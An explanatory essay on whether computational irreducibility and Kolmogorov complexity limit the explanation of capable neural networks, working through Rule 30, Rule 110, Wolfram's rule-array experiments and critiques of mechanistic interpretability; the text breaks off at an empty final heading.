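# Computational irreducibility as a limit on explaining capable neural networks

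## What irreducibility and Kolmogorov complexity each say

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Engineers set the weights by running a training procedure that starts from random values and adjusts them, example by example, until the program's outputs score well. The resulting program works, but the engineers cannot tell how by reading its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what function the network computes, by which internal steps it does so, and, where the network acts in the world, what its actions are aimed at.

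Some writers doubt that anyone can explain a highly capable network, drawing on two ideas from the theory of computation. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, and no algorithm can compute this length for every object. Either idea could lead someone to think that a capable network might have no explanation simpler than itself.

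The step conflates three claims: that some processes have no shortcut (time), that some objects have no description shorter than themselves (length), and that no algorithm finds the shortest description of every object (search). The search claim is a theorem with a half-page proof. The length claim holds for nearly every string of bits, though no fixed set of axioms can prove it of any particular string beyond a certain size. The time claim is still a conjecture in its most famous instance, and there is a cash prize for resolving it.

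### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram set out the claim about time in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). The paper starts from the observation that one can always work out what a physical system will do by simulating every step, and that much of theoretical physics consists of ways to avoid this. For example, a formula can give an idealised planet's position a thousand years from now without simulating the years between. A shortcut is a method that gives a process's outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself uses.

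Wolfram argued that shortcuts work when the predictor can carry out more sophisticated computations than the system can. But some systems are universal computers, which can perform any computation that any other computer can, given a suitable starting state. A predictor is also a computer, so it can't carry out more sophisticated computations than these systems can. Wolfram concluded that the only way to learn what such a system will do is to simulate it or watch it. Seventeen years later, in *A New Kind of Science*, he defined irreducibility as the case where prediction takes almost as many steps as the system's own evolution.

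The rigorous core of the argument is the time hierarchy theorem. Suppose someone had a general predictor that takes any program and any number t and returns, in far fewer than t steps, what the program will have output by step t. We could then write a program D that runs the predictor on D itself (a program can obtain a copy of its own text by a standard trick) and outputs something other than the prediction. Because the predictor is fast, D finishes before step t, so the prediction about D is wrong. Therefore, no such predictor exists.

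This limit applies only to a single fast method meant to cover all programs. A particular program, such as a trained network, may still have its own shortcut, and many programs do.

### Rule 30 by hand

The standard example of a particular process that seems to have no shortcut is Rule 30, a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton of this simple type is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, together with a rule that updates every cell at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 30, a cell takes the value of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour holds a 1. That settles all eight possible cases:

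| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30, which is where the name comes from.

Start with a single 1 in an endless row of 0s. The cell just left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001, so it becomes 1. The 1 itself has 010 and stays 1. The cell to its right has 100 and becomes 1. The next row is therefore 111. For the row after that, the neighbourhoods from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table turns them into 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Two more rounds of the same bookkeeping give:

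```
row 0          1
row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

According to MathWorld's *Rule 30*, the centre column, read downwards, starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and versions of Mathematica before 6.0 used the rule to generate random integers. Running the rule for n steps gives the nth cell of that column. The number of cell updates this takes grows as n squared, so the millionth cell requires on the order of a trillion updates.

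Rule 150, a close relative of Rule 30, shows what a shortcut would look like. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right values, Rule 30 computes p + q + r + qr and keeps the remainder on division by 2. Rule 150 does the same without the qr term. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, gave a formula for the column next to Rule 150's centre column. Counting the starting row as row 1, a cell in that column is 1 if its row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and 0 otherwise. One million in binary ends in six zeros, so the cell in row one million is 0. Finding this value requires checking at most twenty binary digits instead of computing every earlier row.

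Nobody has found anything comparable for Rule 30 or proved that it doesn't exist. In 2019, Wolfram said he strongly suspected that the rule is irreducible. He offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it never becomes periodic, whether 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps.

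Only the question about work bears directly on irreducibility, and even a "yes" to it would not rule out a shortcut. Direct simulation takes about n squared updates, but the threshold in the prize question is only n. Wolfram did not doubt that known regularities in the pattern could reduce the work to somewhat below n squared. A method whose work grew as n to the power 1.5 would take about a thousandth of the work of direct simulation at the millionth cell, but it would not settle the prize question.

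The evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible consists mostly of failed attempts. Wolfram ran many statistical tests on the column and found no significant departure from randomness. He also tried to train neural networks to compute it, without success. These failures are some evidence, but only about the methods people have tried. Lower bounds on computation are hard to prove, and Wolfram pointed out that nearly all the explicit ones are little more than the time needed to read the input.

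All three prize questions remained open in September 2026. On periodicity, Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic, and direct computation showed no repetition in the first billion steps of the centre column. Condrey (2026) then settled the simplest remaining case, proving in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that if the pattern starts from a finite, non-empty arrangement of 1s, no column ever becomes constant. The next case, whether a column can end up alternating with period two, is unsolved.

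A second result from the same month bears more directly on shortcuts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It uses the first 131,072 cells of the centre column to show that any such automaton that reads the binary digits of n from last to first and outputs the nth cell needs at least 8,191 states. The Rule 150 formula needs only a handful, so the bound excludes a shortcut that simple. The paper states that its results do not settle the questions of periodicity, frequency or the amount of computation required.

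In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram went well beyond Rule 30 and claimed that practically all behaviour that is not obviously repetitive or nested is irreducible. He derived this from what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a hypothesis. Rule 30, its best-known example, has still not been proved irreducible after some forty years, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the principle to other systems as if it were a law.

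### What mathematicians have proved about Rule 110

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another automaton of the same size, is a universal computer. His later paper, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009), states the rule in a sentence: a 0 becomes 1 wherever its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 wherever both neighbours are 1. If one encodes a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and its tape into the starting row, the automaton carries out the machine's computation.

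Universality alone gives little information about shortcuts. Cook's construction seemed to need exponentially many steps of Rule 110 to imitate the machine. With that slowdown, a predictor might skip almost all of the automaton's steps and still do as much work as the machine. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed this loophole in 2006 by showing that a polynomial number of steps is enough. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, their 2011 survey, concludes from this that predicting t steps of Rule 110 from a given starting row is P-complete.

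P is the class of problems that a computer working one step at a time can solve in a time that grows as some power of the input's size. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors working in parallel can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. Adding a million numbers is an example, since processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in twenty rounds. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a fast parallel computation. If any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be, and every polynomial-time computation could be sped up in the same way. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NC differ, but no one has proved it.

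If P and NC differ, no parallel machine of feasible size can predict t steps of Rule 110, for every starting row, in a time that grows only as a power of log t. Nobody has proved anything nearly this strong about Rule 30. The theorem is still weaker than the claim that the only way to predict Rule 110 is to run it, because it covers the worst starting rows and may not hold for a typical one. It also allows speed-ups that are large but not exponential, such as cutting t parallel steps to the square root of t. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, which studies a family of automata that model fluids, treats these intermediate speed-ups as a separate question and relies on a further unproved assumption to limit them.

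This result is easy to overstate. For example, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper about which problems require long sequential computations, infers from Rule 110's universality that computing a distant cell requires simulating each step in sequence "without shortcuts". The theorem does not prove this, and the paper's broader point about parallel hardware does not need so strong a premise. Coarser questions about Rule 110 also need not be as hard as computing exact cells, since *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* describes several ways to replace its detailed states with fewer summary states that follow their own rule.

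### Objects without a shorter description

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found a way to measure how many bits it takes to specify an object, which is different from how long a computation takes.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer U print x and stop. The definition ignores running time, so a program that runs for a billion years before stopping counts the same as one that stops after a second. The number of bits in any particular program that prints x and stops is that program's description length, which is an upper bound on K(x).

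The choice of U looks arbitrary, and the invariance theorem limits how much it matters. Let V be a different universal computer. Because U is universal, someone can write an interpreter for V that runs on U, just as people write software that lets one make of computer run another's programs. Put this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x, and the result is a U-program for x. Hence

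K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter (plus a few bits to mark where it ends). The same argument works with U and V exchanged, so the two measures differ by at most a constant, and the constant does not depend on x. Its size can still matter. If the interpreter takes a million bits, the complexity of a hundred-bit string is close to meaningless, because a suitable choice of computer could make it almost anything. For an object of a hundred billion bits, the same constant is a rounding error.

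Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits (one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on). Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter. There are also fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so at every length n, at least one string has no program shorter than itself.

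This argument weights all strings equally, but the strings people care about tend to be exceptions. English text, photographs and the decimal digits of pi all have descriptions much shorter than the originals, because the processes that produced them were nothing like coin flips. To apply "most objects are incompressible" to a particular object, one has to argue that it resembles a random draw from all strings of its length.

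### Why no algorithm finds the shortest description

Trying every program shorter than x and keeping the shortest that prints x is not a reliable way to compute K(x), because some programs run forever and no general method can tell them from programs that are merely slow. Proving that every other procedure also fails takes a further argument, which usually adapts the Berry paradox, named after the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry.

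Berry's puzzle concerns the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". Only finitely many phrases have under sixty letters, so some integers have no such definition, and one of them must be the smallest. Yet the phrase has fewer than sixty letters and appears to define that integer. In English, the contradiction can be blamed on the vagueness of "definable", but using programs as the definitions removes the vagueness and turns the puzzle into a proof.

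Suppose a k-bit program computes K(x) for every x. We can use it to build a larger program B that contains a number m. B goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, prints the first string whose complexity is at least m, and stops. Such a string exists by the counting argument, so B does stop.

B contains the k bits of the supposed program, a fixed number of bits for the loop, and the number m, which takes only about log m bits to write down. If the supposed program and the loop together take 10,000 bits and m is one million, then m adds twenty bits, plus a few to separate it from the rest of B. B is therefore not much longer than 10,000 bits, yet it prints a string that, by construction, no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program that computes K can exist.

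The theorem still allows upper bounds on K(x), since the length of any program that prints x and stops is one. A procedure can even reach K(x) itself. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on, and records the length of the shortest program so far that has printed x and stopped. This length never increases, and after some finite time it equals K(x). But there is no general way to recognise when that has happened, because a shorter program may still be running. If only programs that finish within a set number of steps count, exhaustive search can find the minimum, though it takes an infeasible amount of computation. Time-bounded measures of structure build on that restriction.

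Lower bounds, by contrast, can be proved only up to a limit. In the early 1970s Chaitin proved that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof, strong enough to express statements about programs) has a constant L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any specific string x. The proof uses Berry's puzzle again. Since checking a proof is mechanical, a program C can list all the system's proofs one by one, find the first proof that some specific string has complexity greater than L, and print that string. C consists of a fixed text, which encodes the axioms and the search, plus about log L bits for the number L. We can choose L to be larger than that total. If C ever found such a proof, it would print a string that, according to the proof, no program of L bits or fewer can print, but C itself has fewer than L bits. A consistent system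 therefore contains no such proof, and C searches forever.

For the axioms that mathematicians ordinarily use, the search would take only a few pages of code, so L is small compared with any object of practical size. If you toss a coin ten million times and write down the outcomes, the counting argument gives odds of better than a thousand to one that the string's complexity is within ten bits of its full length. Yet no proof from those axioms can establish this for that string, or even establish that its complexity exceeds L.

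As a result, someone who hopes for a short description of a large object can never be sure of having found the shortest, and someone who thinks no short description exists can never prove it, at least when the cutoff for "short" is above L and the description has to be exact. Wolfram's 1985 paper includes a related result, that it is undecidable which model of a given set of data is the simplest. This result appears a few paragraphs from his claims about irreducible processes, which may be one reason later writers treat the two as the same point.

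### Length and time come apart

They are not the same point, and a quantity that Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s makes the difference easy to see. The logical depth of an object is the running time of the shortest, or nearly shortest, program that produces it. (The "nearly" is there because a program a few bits longer than the minimum may run vastly faster, and it would be perverse to ignore it.) An object is deep if its compact descriptions all take a long time to unfold. Three strings of roughly similar size come out very differently:

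| Object | Length of its best known description | Time to produce it from that description |
|---|---|---|
| The digit 7, a million times over | Very short: the digit, the count and a loop | About a million steps |
| Row one million of Rule 30 (about two million cells) | Very short: the rule, the starting cell and the row number | About a trillion cell updates, unless someone finds a shortcut |
| A million coin flips | About a million bits, almost certainly | About a million steps |

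The repeated digit has a short description, and a program can generate it as fast as a computer can print. The coin flips need a long description, but a program can also generate them quickly because it merely copies out the flips it contains. Both strings are therefore shallow. Only the row of Rule 30 seems deep, and it would turn out to be shallow if someone found a compact program that produced it directly. If Rule 30 starts from a million coin flips instead of a single 1, a late row probably needs a description that is long and also takes a long time to run.

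The object's length matters here. The millionth cell of the centre column is a single bit, so either a program that prints 0 or one that prints 1 will produce it immediately. The work is in finding out which program is right. Wolfram's prize question is therefore about a method that handles every n, since each individual cell is easy to describe.

An irreducible process has no substantially *faster* route to its outcome than running it, but its description can be short. Rule 30 can be described in the eight columns of a small table, yet there appears to be no method much faster than running it. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram suspected that the rules behind complex behaviour are often very simple, and he located the irreducible effort in working out their consequences. The phrase "no description shorter than running it", sometimes used of irreducible systems, confuses a length with a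 duration. "No shorter description" applies to incompressible objects, like the coin flips, which need not take long to produce.

### The question for a network

A trained network already comes with an exact description. If it has a billion weights, each stored in sixteen bits, the description is a file of sixteen billion bits. Together with a short program for running it, the file reproduces every output of the network. One pass through the network, from input to output, is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that a computer completes in a known and usually short time. The results above are consistent with both facts, but they do not make the file intelligible.

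A network's weights already describe its behaviour, and running them takes a finite amount of computation. The useful question is whether another description is much shorter than the weights, or much faster to work through than the forward pass, while staying accurate enough to rely on. A faithful explanation here is a description from which one can recover the system's behaviour exactly or within a stated error. The allowance for error is important because the theorems about K(x) concern exact reproduction. Engineers routinely round a network's weights from sixteen bits to four, which shortens the file by a factor of four and often changes the outputs only slightly. The discarded bits may well be incompressible, but most purposes don't require them.

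A rounded file is no easier to understand than the original, and interpretability researchers want more than a fourfold reduction in size. A thick textbook holds perhaps ten million bits of text. A person could read an explanation of that length, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter than the billion-weight file. How accurately a description of roughly that size can capture what a capable network does depends on what training puts into the weights.

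## The view that trained networks run irreducible computations

Wolfram argued in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024) that the computation a network learns in training is mostly irreducible. He thinks a trained network gets its answers from a complicated process that happens to produce them, and that nobody should expect a general explanation of why that process works. His evidence comes from toy systems small enough to draw in full, so readers can check how much of his conclusion the drawings support.

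### Rule arrays

Wolfram started with an ordinary network of about a hundred weights, which he trained to compute a step function that jumps between 0 and 1. He plotted the value of every node for every input and still could not see how the network reached its answer. He then simplified the network to find out which features it needed in order to learn. Networks in which each node takes only two inputs could still learn the function. The simplest version he tried has no numerical weights.

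He calls it a rule array. Like Rule 30, it is a row of cells that changes step by step, but each cell at each step has its own rule, chosen from two possibilities. In his first example, these are Rule 4 and Rule 146. Under Rule 4, a cell will hold a 1 at the next step only if it holds a 1 now and both its neighbours hold 0. Under Rule 146, it will hold a 1 if all three cells hold 1, or if it holds a 0 and exactly one neighbour holds a 1. With the steps written one below another, the array forms a grid, and the rule chosen for each place in the grid acts like a weight in a network.

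To train the array, Wolfram flips a randomly chosen entry from one rule to the other, runs the array, and keeps the flip unless the result is further from the target.

Wolfram's first target was a pattern that starts from a single 1, survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. The search reached it easily, and different random sequences of flips led to different arrays. A few arrays were simple, but in most the pattern was irregular and died at the right moment for no reason that he could identify.

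A person can solve the same problem in a minute by filling the grid with Rule 4, under which a lone 1 stays where it is, and then putting a single Rule 146 in that cell's column at the step where the pattern should end. Rule 146 turns a 1 between two 0s into a 0. The neighbours are still under Rule 4 and remain 0, so the row is empty from then on. Wolfram noted that one well-placed entry is enough, and that the mutation search normally does not find this solution.

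He then trained a rule array to compute the step function. The position of a single 1 in the top row represents the input x, and the position of a 1 in the bottom row represents the output. He kept each mutation that did not increase the total error over the training examples. After 50,000 mutations the array came close to computing the function. Other runs produced different arrays that almost always computed it accurately, and he could find no mechanism in those either.

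In further experiments, he built arrays from the logical operations AND and XOR to compute functions of three bits, such as the update rule of Rule 30. A systematic search found the smallest arrays that work, and mutation found somewhat larger ones. He also built arrays by hand, translating a formula into the grid one operation at a time. These were larger than the arrays from either search, and they were the only ones he found easy to follow.

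Wolfram concluded that there is a trade-off between predicting a system and having it make full use of computation. People can know in advance what a system will do only if it is computationally reducible, but a system that makes the richest use of computation will be capable of irreducible behaviour. He thinks that forcing machine learning to produce only understandable solutions would probably prevent the kind of success it has had. He compared a trained network to a wall that someone builds from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were there.

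He allows that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that follow simple laws. Nobody can track the individual molecules of a gas, for example, but the gas as a whole obeys simple laws. His example for networks is the smooth curve along which the error often falls during training. He doubts that such pockets will include anything people want to know, since a training curve doesn't show what the network is computing.

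The exception for reducible pockets could narrow the claim considerably. If a network's goal lies in one of these pockets, irreducibility elsewhere in the network does not prevent anyone from finding it. The rule-array experiments provide no evidence on whether it does, because none of the arrays has a goal.

### What a complicated picture shows

In the array that learned the step function, someone can find where the 1 in the bottom row will be for a given x by updating every cell in the grid, or just by checking where x lies relative to the jumps. The second method works because Wolfram trained the array to compute that function. It is a full shortcut, and one exists whenever a system has learned a function that people can already compute with less work. The 50-step pattern is another example, since people know what it will do at step 50 without running it.

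There is no known shortcut for predicting the cells in between or what the array does with unfamiliar inputs. Wolfram tried starting rows with several 1s and found no simple description of which rows lead to which outcome. His evidence is therefore about the array's mechanism, and the function it learned may still be simple. He also thinks that machine learning will usually fail at tasks that require one specific irreducible computation, and that it succeeds at many "human-like tasks". If he is right, irreducibility is mostly a feature of how networks reach their answers, and the answers themselves may not require it.

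Nobody has a formula for the function a language model has learned, so a formula can't serve as a shortcut as it does for the array. But that only means the array is a poor guide to language models on this point.

The pictures are weak evidence even about mechanism. The smallest AND/XOR arrays have no obvious structure either, yet each computes a table with only eight entries, which nobody would call irreducible. Irreducibility is also most meaningful for a process that can run for more and more steps, which Rule 30 can do but an array of fixed size can't. And a shortcut can't be found just by looking, since the short formula for a column of Rule 150 comes from algebra and would be very hard to guess from the pattern.

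Wolfram recognised no mechanism in most of the solutions, but he did not prove that any of his arrays is irreducible. He wrote that the search ends up using "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes", an expectation that rests on his unproved Principle of Computational Equivalence.

If training reliably produced solutions that no one could follow, networks would still be hard to explain in practice, whether those solutions were irreducible or merely unrecognised. Whether training does produce such solutions depends on how closely real training resembles a search by random mutation.

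### Mutation search and gradient training

A mutation search that keeps harmless changes spends much of its time drifting among equally good arrays. In one run towards a lifetime of 30 steps, Wolfram counted 1,705 mutations, of which the search kept 780. Many mutations accumulated during long stretches in which the lifetime did not change. Such a search will tend to end up at a typical solution, which will be messy if messy solutions vastly outnumber tidy ones. Drift also offers a simpler explanation than irreducibility, the one Wolfram gives, for why the search doesn't get stuck.

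Engineers train neural networks by a much more directed process than flipping entries in a rule array and keeping whatever does no harm. At each step they compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then move all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This procedure leaves a weight unchanged if it has no effect on the error, but engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which shrinks it. Some randomness remains because each step uses a random sample of the training examples. There is separate evidence that networks favour simple functions, which mutation experiments on rule arrays cannot address.

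The 2024 essay contains a partial test of whether the difference matters. Wolfram tried a discrete version of steepest descent, in which he checked every possible flip at each step and made the one that helped most. On the lifetime problem, starting from a uniform array, this method slowly found a solution that he called very "mechanical". So changing the search method on the same kind of problem produced a mechanism that a person could see. On the step function, the method quickly got stuck almost every time, so the test doesn't show what a successful directed search would have found there.

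One observation supports Wolfram's view. He began with an ordinary, conventionally trained network and found it no easier to read than the arrays. But that network was about the smallest that could learn the function, and his own three-bit examples suggest that the smallest solutions are among the hardest to follow. A larger network trained on the same function would have been a better comparison.

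### Stricter targets, simpler solutions

In *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025), Wolfram reported experiments that seem to conflict with his earlier conclusion. He returned to ordinary cellular automata, with four colours and one rule for the whole grid, and evolved the rule by mutation. One target was a row of three equal blocks, red, blue and yellow, after 50 steps. The patterns looked irreducible early in the search, but after about 4,000 mutations it had found a rule that met the target exactly and produced an almost completely simple pattern.

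Other exact targets gave similar results, although some complicated patches usually remained. Wolfram calls such behaviour "mechanoidal", meaning it contains recognisable pieces of mechanism. Rules picked at random rarely show it.

Another target was to have all four colours in equal numbers after 50 steps. In most of the solutions Wolfram examined, the numbers were equal at step 50 but not just before or after it, and changing a single cell usually ruined the result. He then ran the search again with a harder test, in which a mutation survived only if the rule still did as well when he disturbed the pattern. The exact solutions this produced looked simple, but the complexity returned when he allowed even slightly inexact ones. He also repeated the 50-step lifetime task, and most of the solutions again had no obvious mechanism. He attributes this to the target not being strict enough to remove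 the irreducibility.

In 2024 Wolfram expected that requiring understandable solutions would reduce performance. When he required better performance in 2025, the solutions also became more understandable. The messy pictures of 2024 may therefore have resulted in large part from undemanding targets.

He applied the finding mainly to biology, and it's hard to say whether it counts for or against irreducibility in large networks. He found the effect when the goal was computationally simple and the search ran long enough to reach it. Predicting the next word of human text is not obviously a simple goal in this sense, and no language model reaches zero error at it. But a useful network has to cope with endless small variations in its input, and roughly this kind of disturbance led to simple solutions in the colour experiment.

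Wolfram measured the patterns' complexity with a standard file-compression program, and found that the compressed size rose early in the search and then fell. Compressed size is only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, and here the bound is loose. Each pattern contains about 2,600 cells, but the rule behind it takes only 128 bits to write down (64 neighbourhoods, with two bits each for the new colour). The rule, the starting cell and the number of steps together describe the pattern exactly, but the compression program can't find that description. The measurements therefore track how much regularity a standard program can detect, which may be a fair stand-in for how much a person can see but is not the same as irreducibility.

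Wolfram also reported that the choice of search strategy makes little difference overall. To support this, he compared how many errors remain and how many steps the search needs. These comparisons do not cover the mechanisms that different strategies find, so they do not explain the result of his 2024 steepest-descent run.

### Agents in an unpredictable environment

According to a different argument, which has circulated among AI safety researchers since 2022, the irreducibility lies in the interaction between an agent and its environment. The argument starts from a comparison between large networks and organisms. Both are products of a long process of adjustment that nobody planned in detail, so biological systems may be the best guide to how predictable large networks will be.

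Beckage and colleagues, a group of ecologists, give three reasons to think that ecosystems are computationally irreducible. It is hard to state in advance which features of the environment will matter to a species, species interact in complicated ways, and they create new niches. An advanced AI agent acting in the world would plausibly be irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to find out what the agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, and data about its internals would not provide a faster method.

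The argument still allows coarse predictions. An ecologist can't say which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest canopy, but can roughly predict the overall mix of species. Such predictions tend to be robust and limited in scope. Precise ones, such as Fisher's explanation of why most species produce equal numbers of males and females, are rare. On this view, plans for AI safety should rely on simple measures, such as restricting what an agent can do, and on careful testing, because tracing the circuits of a large model will take too long to help.

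Proponents of the argument cite the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate a brain from the bottom up, as a cautionary example. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted the project, and it never produced the model it promised. They attribute this to irreducibility, but the project's critics had more ordinary complaints. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of a larger-scale simulation "radically premature", and there was also a dispute over changes that sidelined the scientists who study thought and behaviour. A project can fail because it starts before anyone knows enough, even if the system it studies can be explained.

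Neuroscientists cannot read off the hundred trillion connections in a brain, but a network's weights are all in a file. Anyone with the file can run the network repeatedly on the same input and alter one part at a time. The failure of a brain simulation is therefore weak evidence about networks, though this difference doesn't refute irreducibility.

More seriously, the argument conflates an agent's policy with its history. The policy is the complete mapping from situations to actions. The history is what the agent actually does over some period, such as a year, and it also depends on which situations the agent encounters. For example, a thermostat might turn on the heating whenever the room falls below 18 degrees. That policy fits in one sentence, but nobody can predict what time the heating will come on next 14 March, because nobody can forecast the weather that far ahead. The only way to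 find out may be to wait, and this has nothing to do with how the thermostat works inside.

An agent and its environment can be irreducible together even when the agent's policy or goal has a short description. For example, one can expect a strong chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. The ecologists concede that an ecosystem's behaviour is often easy to explain in hindsight, even when nobody could have predicted it. If they are right, irreducibility limits forecasting much more than explanation.

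The argument does succeed against one kind of safety plan, one that requires a list of everything an agent will do in an open-ended environment, because studying the agent's weights will not provide that list.

### Complexity without irreducibility

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reverse-engineering without using the idea of irreducibility. They describe networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, non-linear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting from their smallest parts. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron.

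They think it unlikely that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into an explanation of under a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, the model might have been made far smaller. They add that any drastic compression leaves out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in those cases.

The worry about rare cases is serious, but a paragraph is a very strict limit. A terabyte is a billion times larger than a kilobyte, and plenty of what people understand about the world takes a textbook to write down. A short description also doesn't imply that an equally capable system could run with little computation, as Rule 30 illustrates.

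The other evidence for this view is the track record of attempts to explain networks. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on, but researchers found in 2020 that the maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one specific task, but the components they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler features, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

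Hendrycks and Hiscott estimated that all this work had yielded roughly nothing. Three months later, Potts (2025) disagreed in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writing that the number of success stories was rising fast. Like the failed attempts to find a shortcut for Rule 30, the failures are evidence about the methods people tried. They would be stronger evidence of a limit in principle if every method had failed in the same way, but the methods failed in rather different ways.

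Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead. Researchers would look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. They say that higher-level analysis is often enough to understand or predict a complex system. In Wolfram's terms, this approach assumes that networks have useful pockets of reducibility. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the view that networks have no high-level explanation, so although the essay and Wolfram share a target, their reasons are in tension. The objection about rare cases also applies to the top-down method, because a summary of activity across thousands of neurons leaves out detail too.

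### When only a copy will do

In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), the physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller proposed a property called computational sourcehood, which would limit explanation more severely than irreducibility does. A process has this property if reproducing its outputs typically requires an almost exact, step-by-step simulation of all its functionally relevant parts, however long the simulation takes.

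Krumm and Müller were writing about free will. They imagine a cook called John, who on some mornings remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan John and his apartment overnight, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer predict what he will have for breakfast. The prediction turns out to be correct. Krumm and Müller think that whether John should conclude that his feelings played no part in the decision depends on how the computer reached its prediction, not on how fast it did so. If any successful simulation has to contain counterparts of his memories and emotions, then John, understood as that collection of thoughts, was the source of the decision both in the safe and in his apartment.

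Irreducibility does not imply sourcehood, because it only excludes predictions that are substantially faster than the process. Suppose someone found a way to compute cells in the centre column of Rule 30 that took longer than running the rule but never generated any of its rows. Rule 30 might still be irreducible, but it would lack sourcehood, because its outputs could be computed without reproducing its steps. If every predictor has to reproduce the process's steps, none can be much faster than the process, so sourcehood does imply irreducibility.

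Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, tried to turn this into a precise conjecture about universal computers. Let U be a universal machine that receives a description p of some program T, together with an input x, and produces whatever T would produce. A textbook universal machine does this by imitating T one step at a time. For such a machine there is a simple function φ that reads the state of T off the state of U:

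state of T after t steps = φ(state of U after τ(t) steps),

where τ(t) is the moment at which U finishes imitating step t. The conjecture is that every universal machine behaves like this for a large class of programs, on most inputs.

The conjecture can't hold for all programs. Krumm and Müller describe a program that reads an input of length n, computes the 2^n-th prime number, and stops without printing anything. One can easily modify a universal machine to recognise this program's description and stop at once, giving the correct (empty) output without any simulation. Adding unused internal states to the program gives infinitely many more counterexamples. The conjecture therefore has to exclude wasteful programs. It also needs a definition of "simple" for φ, since a function with unlimited power could do all the simulating by itself. Krumm and Müller say they have not fully answered whether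 a sensible definition exists.

If one does, and trained networks have the property, then any explanation good enough to reproduce a network's outputs would have to contain a near-copy of its functional parts. How much this would limit interpretability depends on how much of the network is functional. In the prime-number program, nearly all the work is irrelevant to the output. If the same is true of much of the arithmetic in a network, the near-copy could be far smaller than the network. Sourcehood would also help researchers in one way, because an explanation that predicted the outputs could not be based on the wrong mechanism.

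Wolfram's experiments give some reason to doubt that trained systems are like this. Separate runs produced different rule arrays for the same step function, so running one array can reproduce what another does to its training inputs without obviously copying any of its steps. This shows that the informal idea can easily fail when applied to a network's behaviour on familiar inputs. It is not a counterexample to the formal conjecture, which concerns machines that can simulate any program.

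### From universality to misalignment

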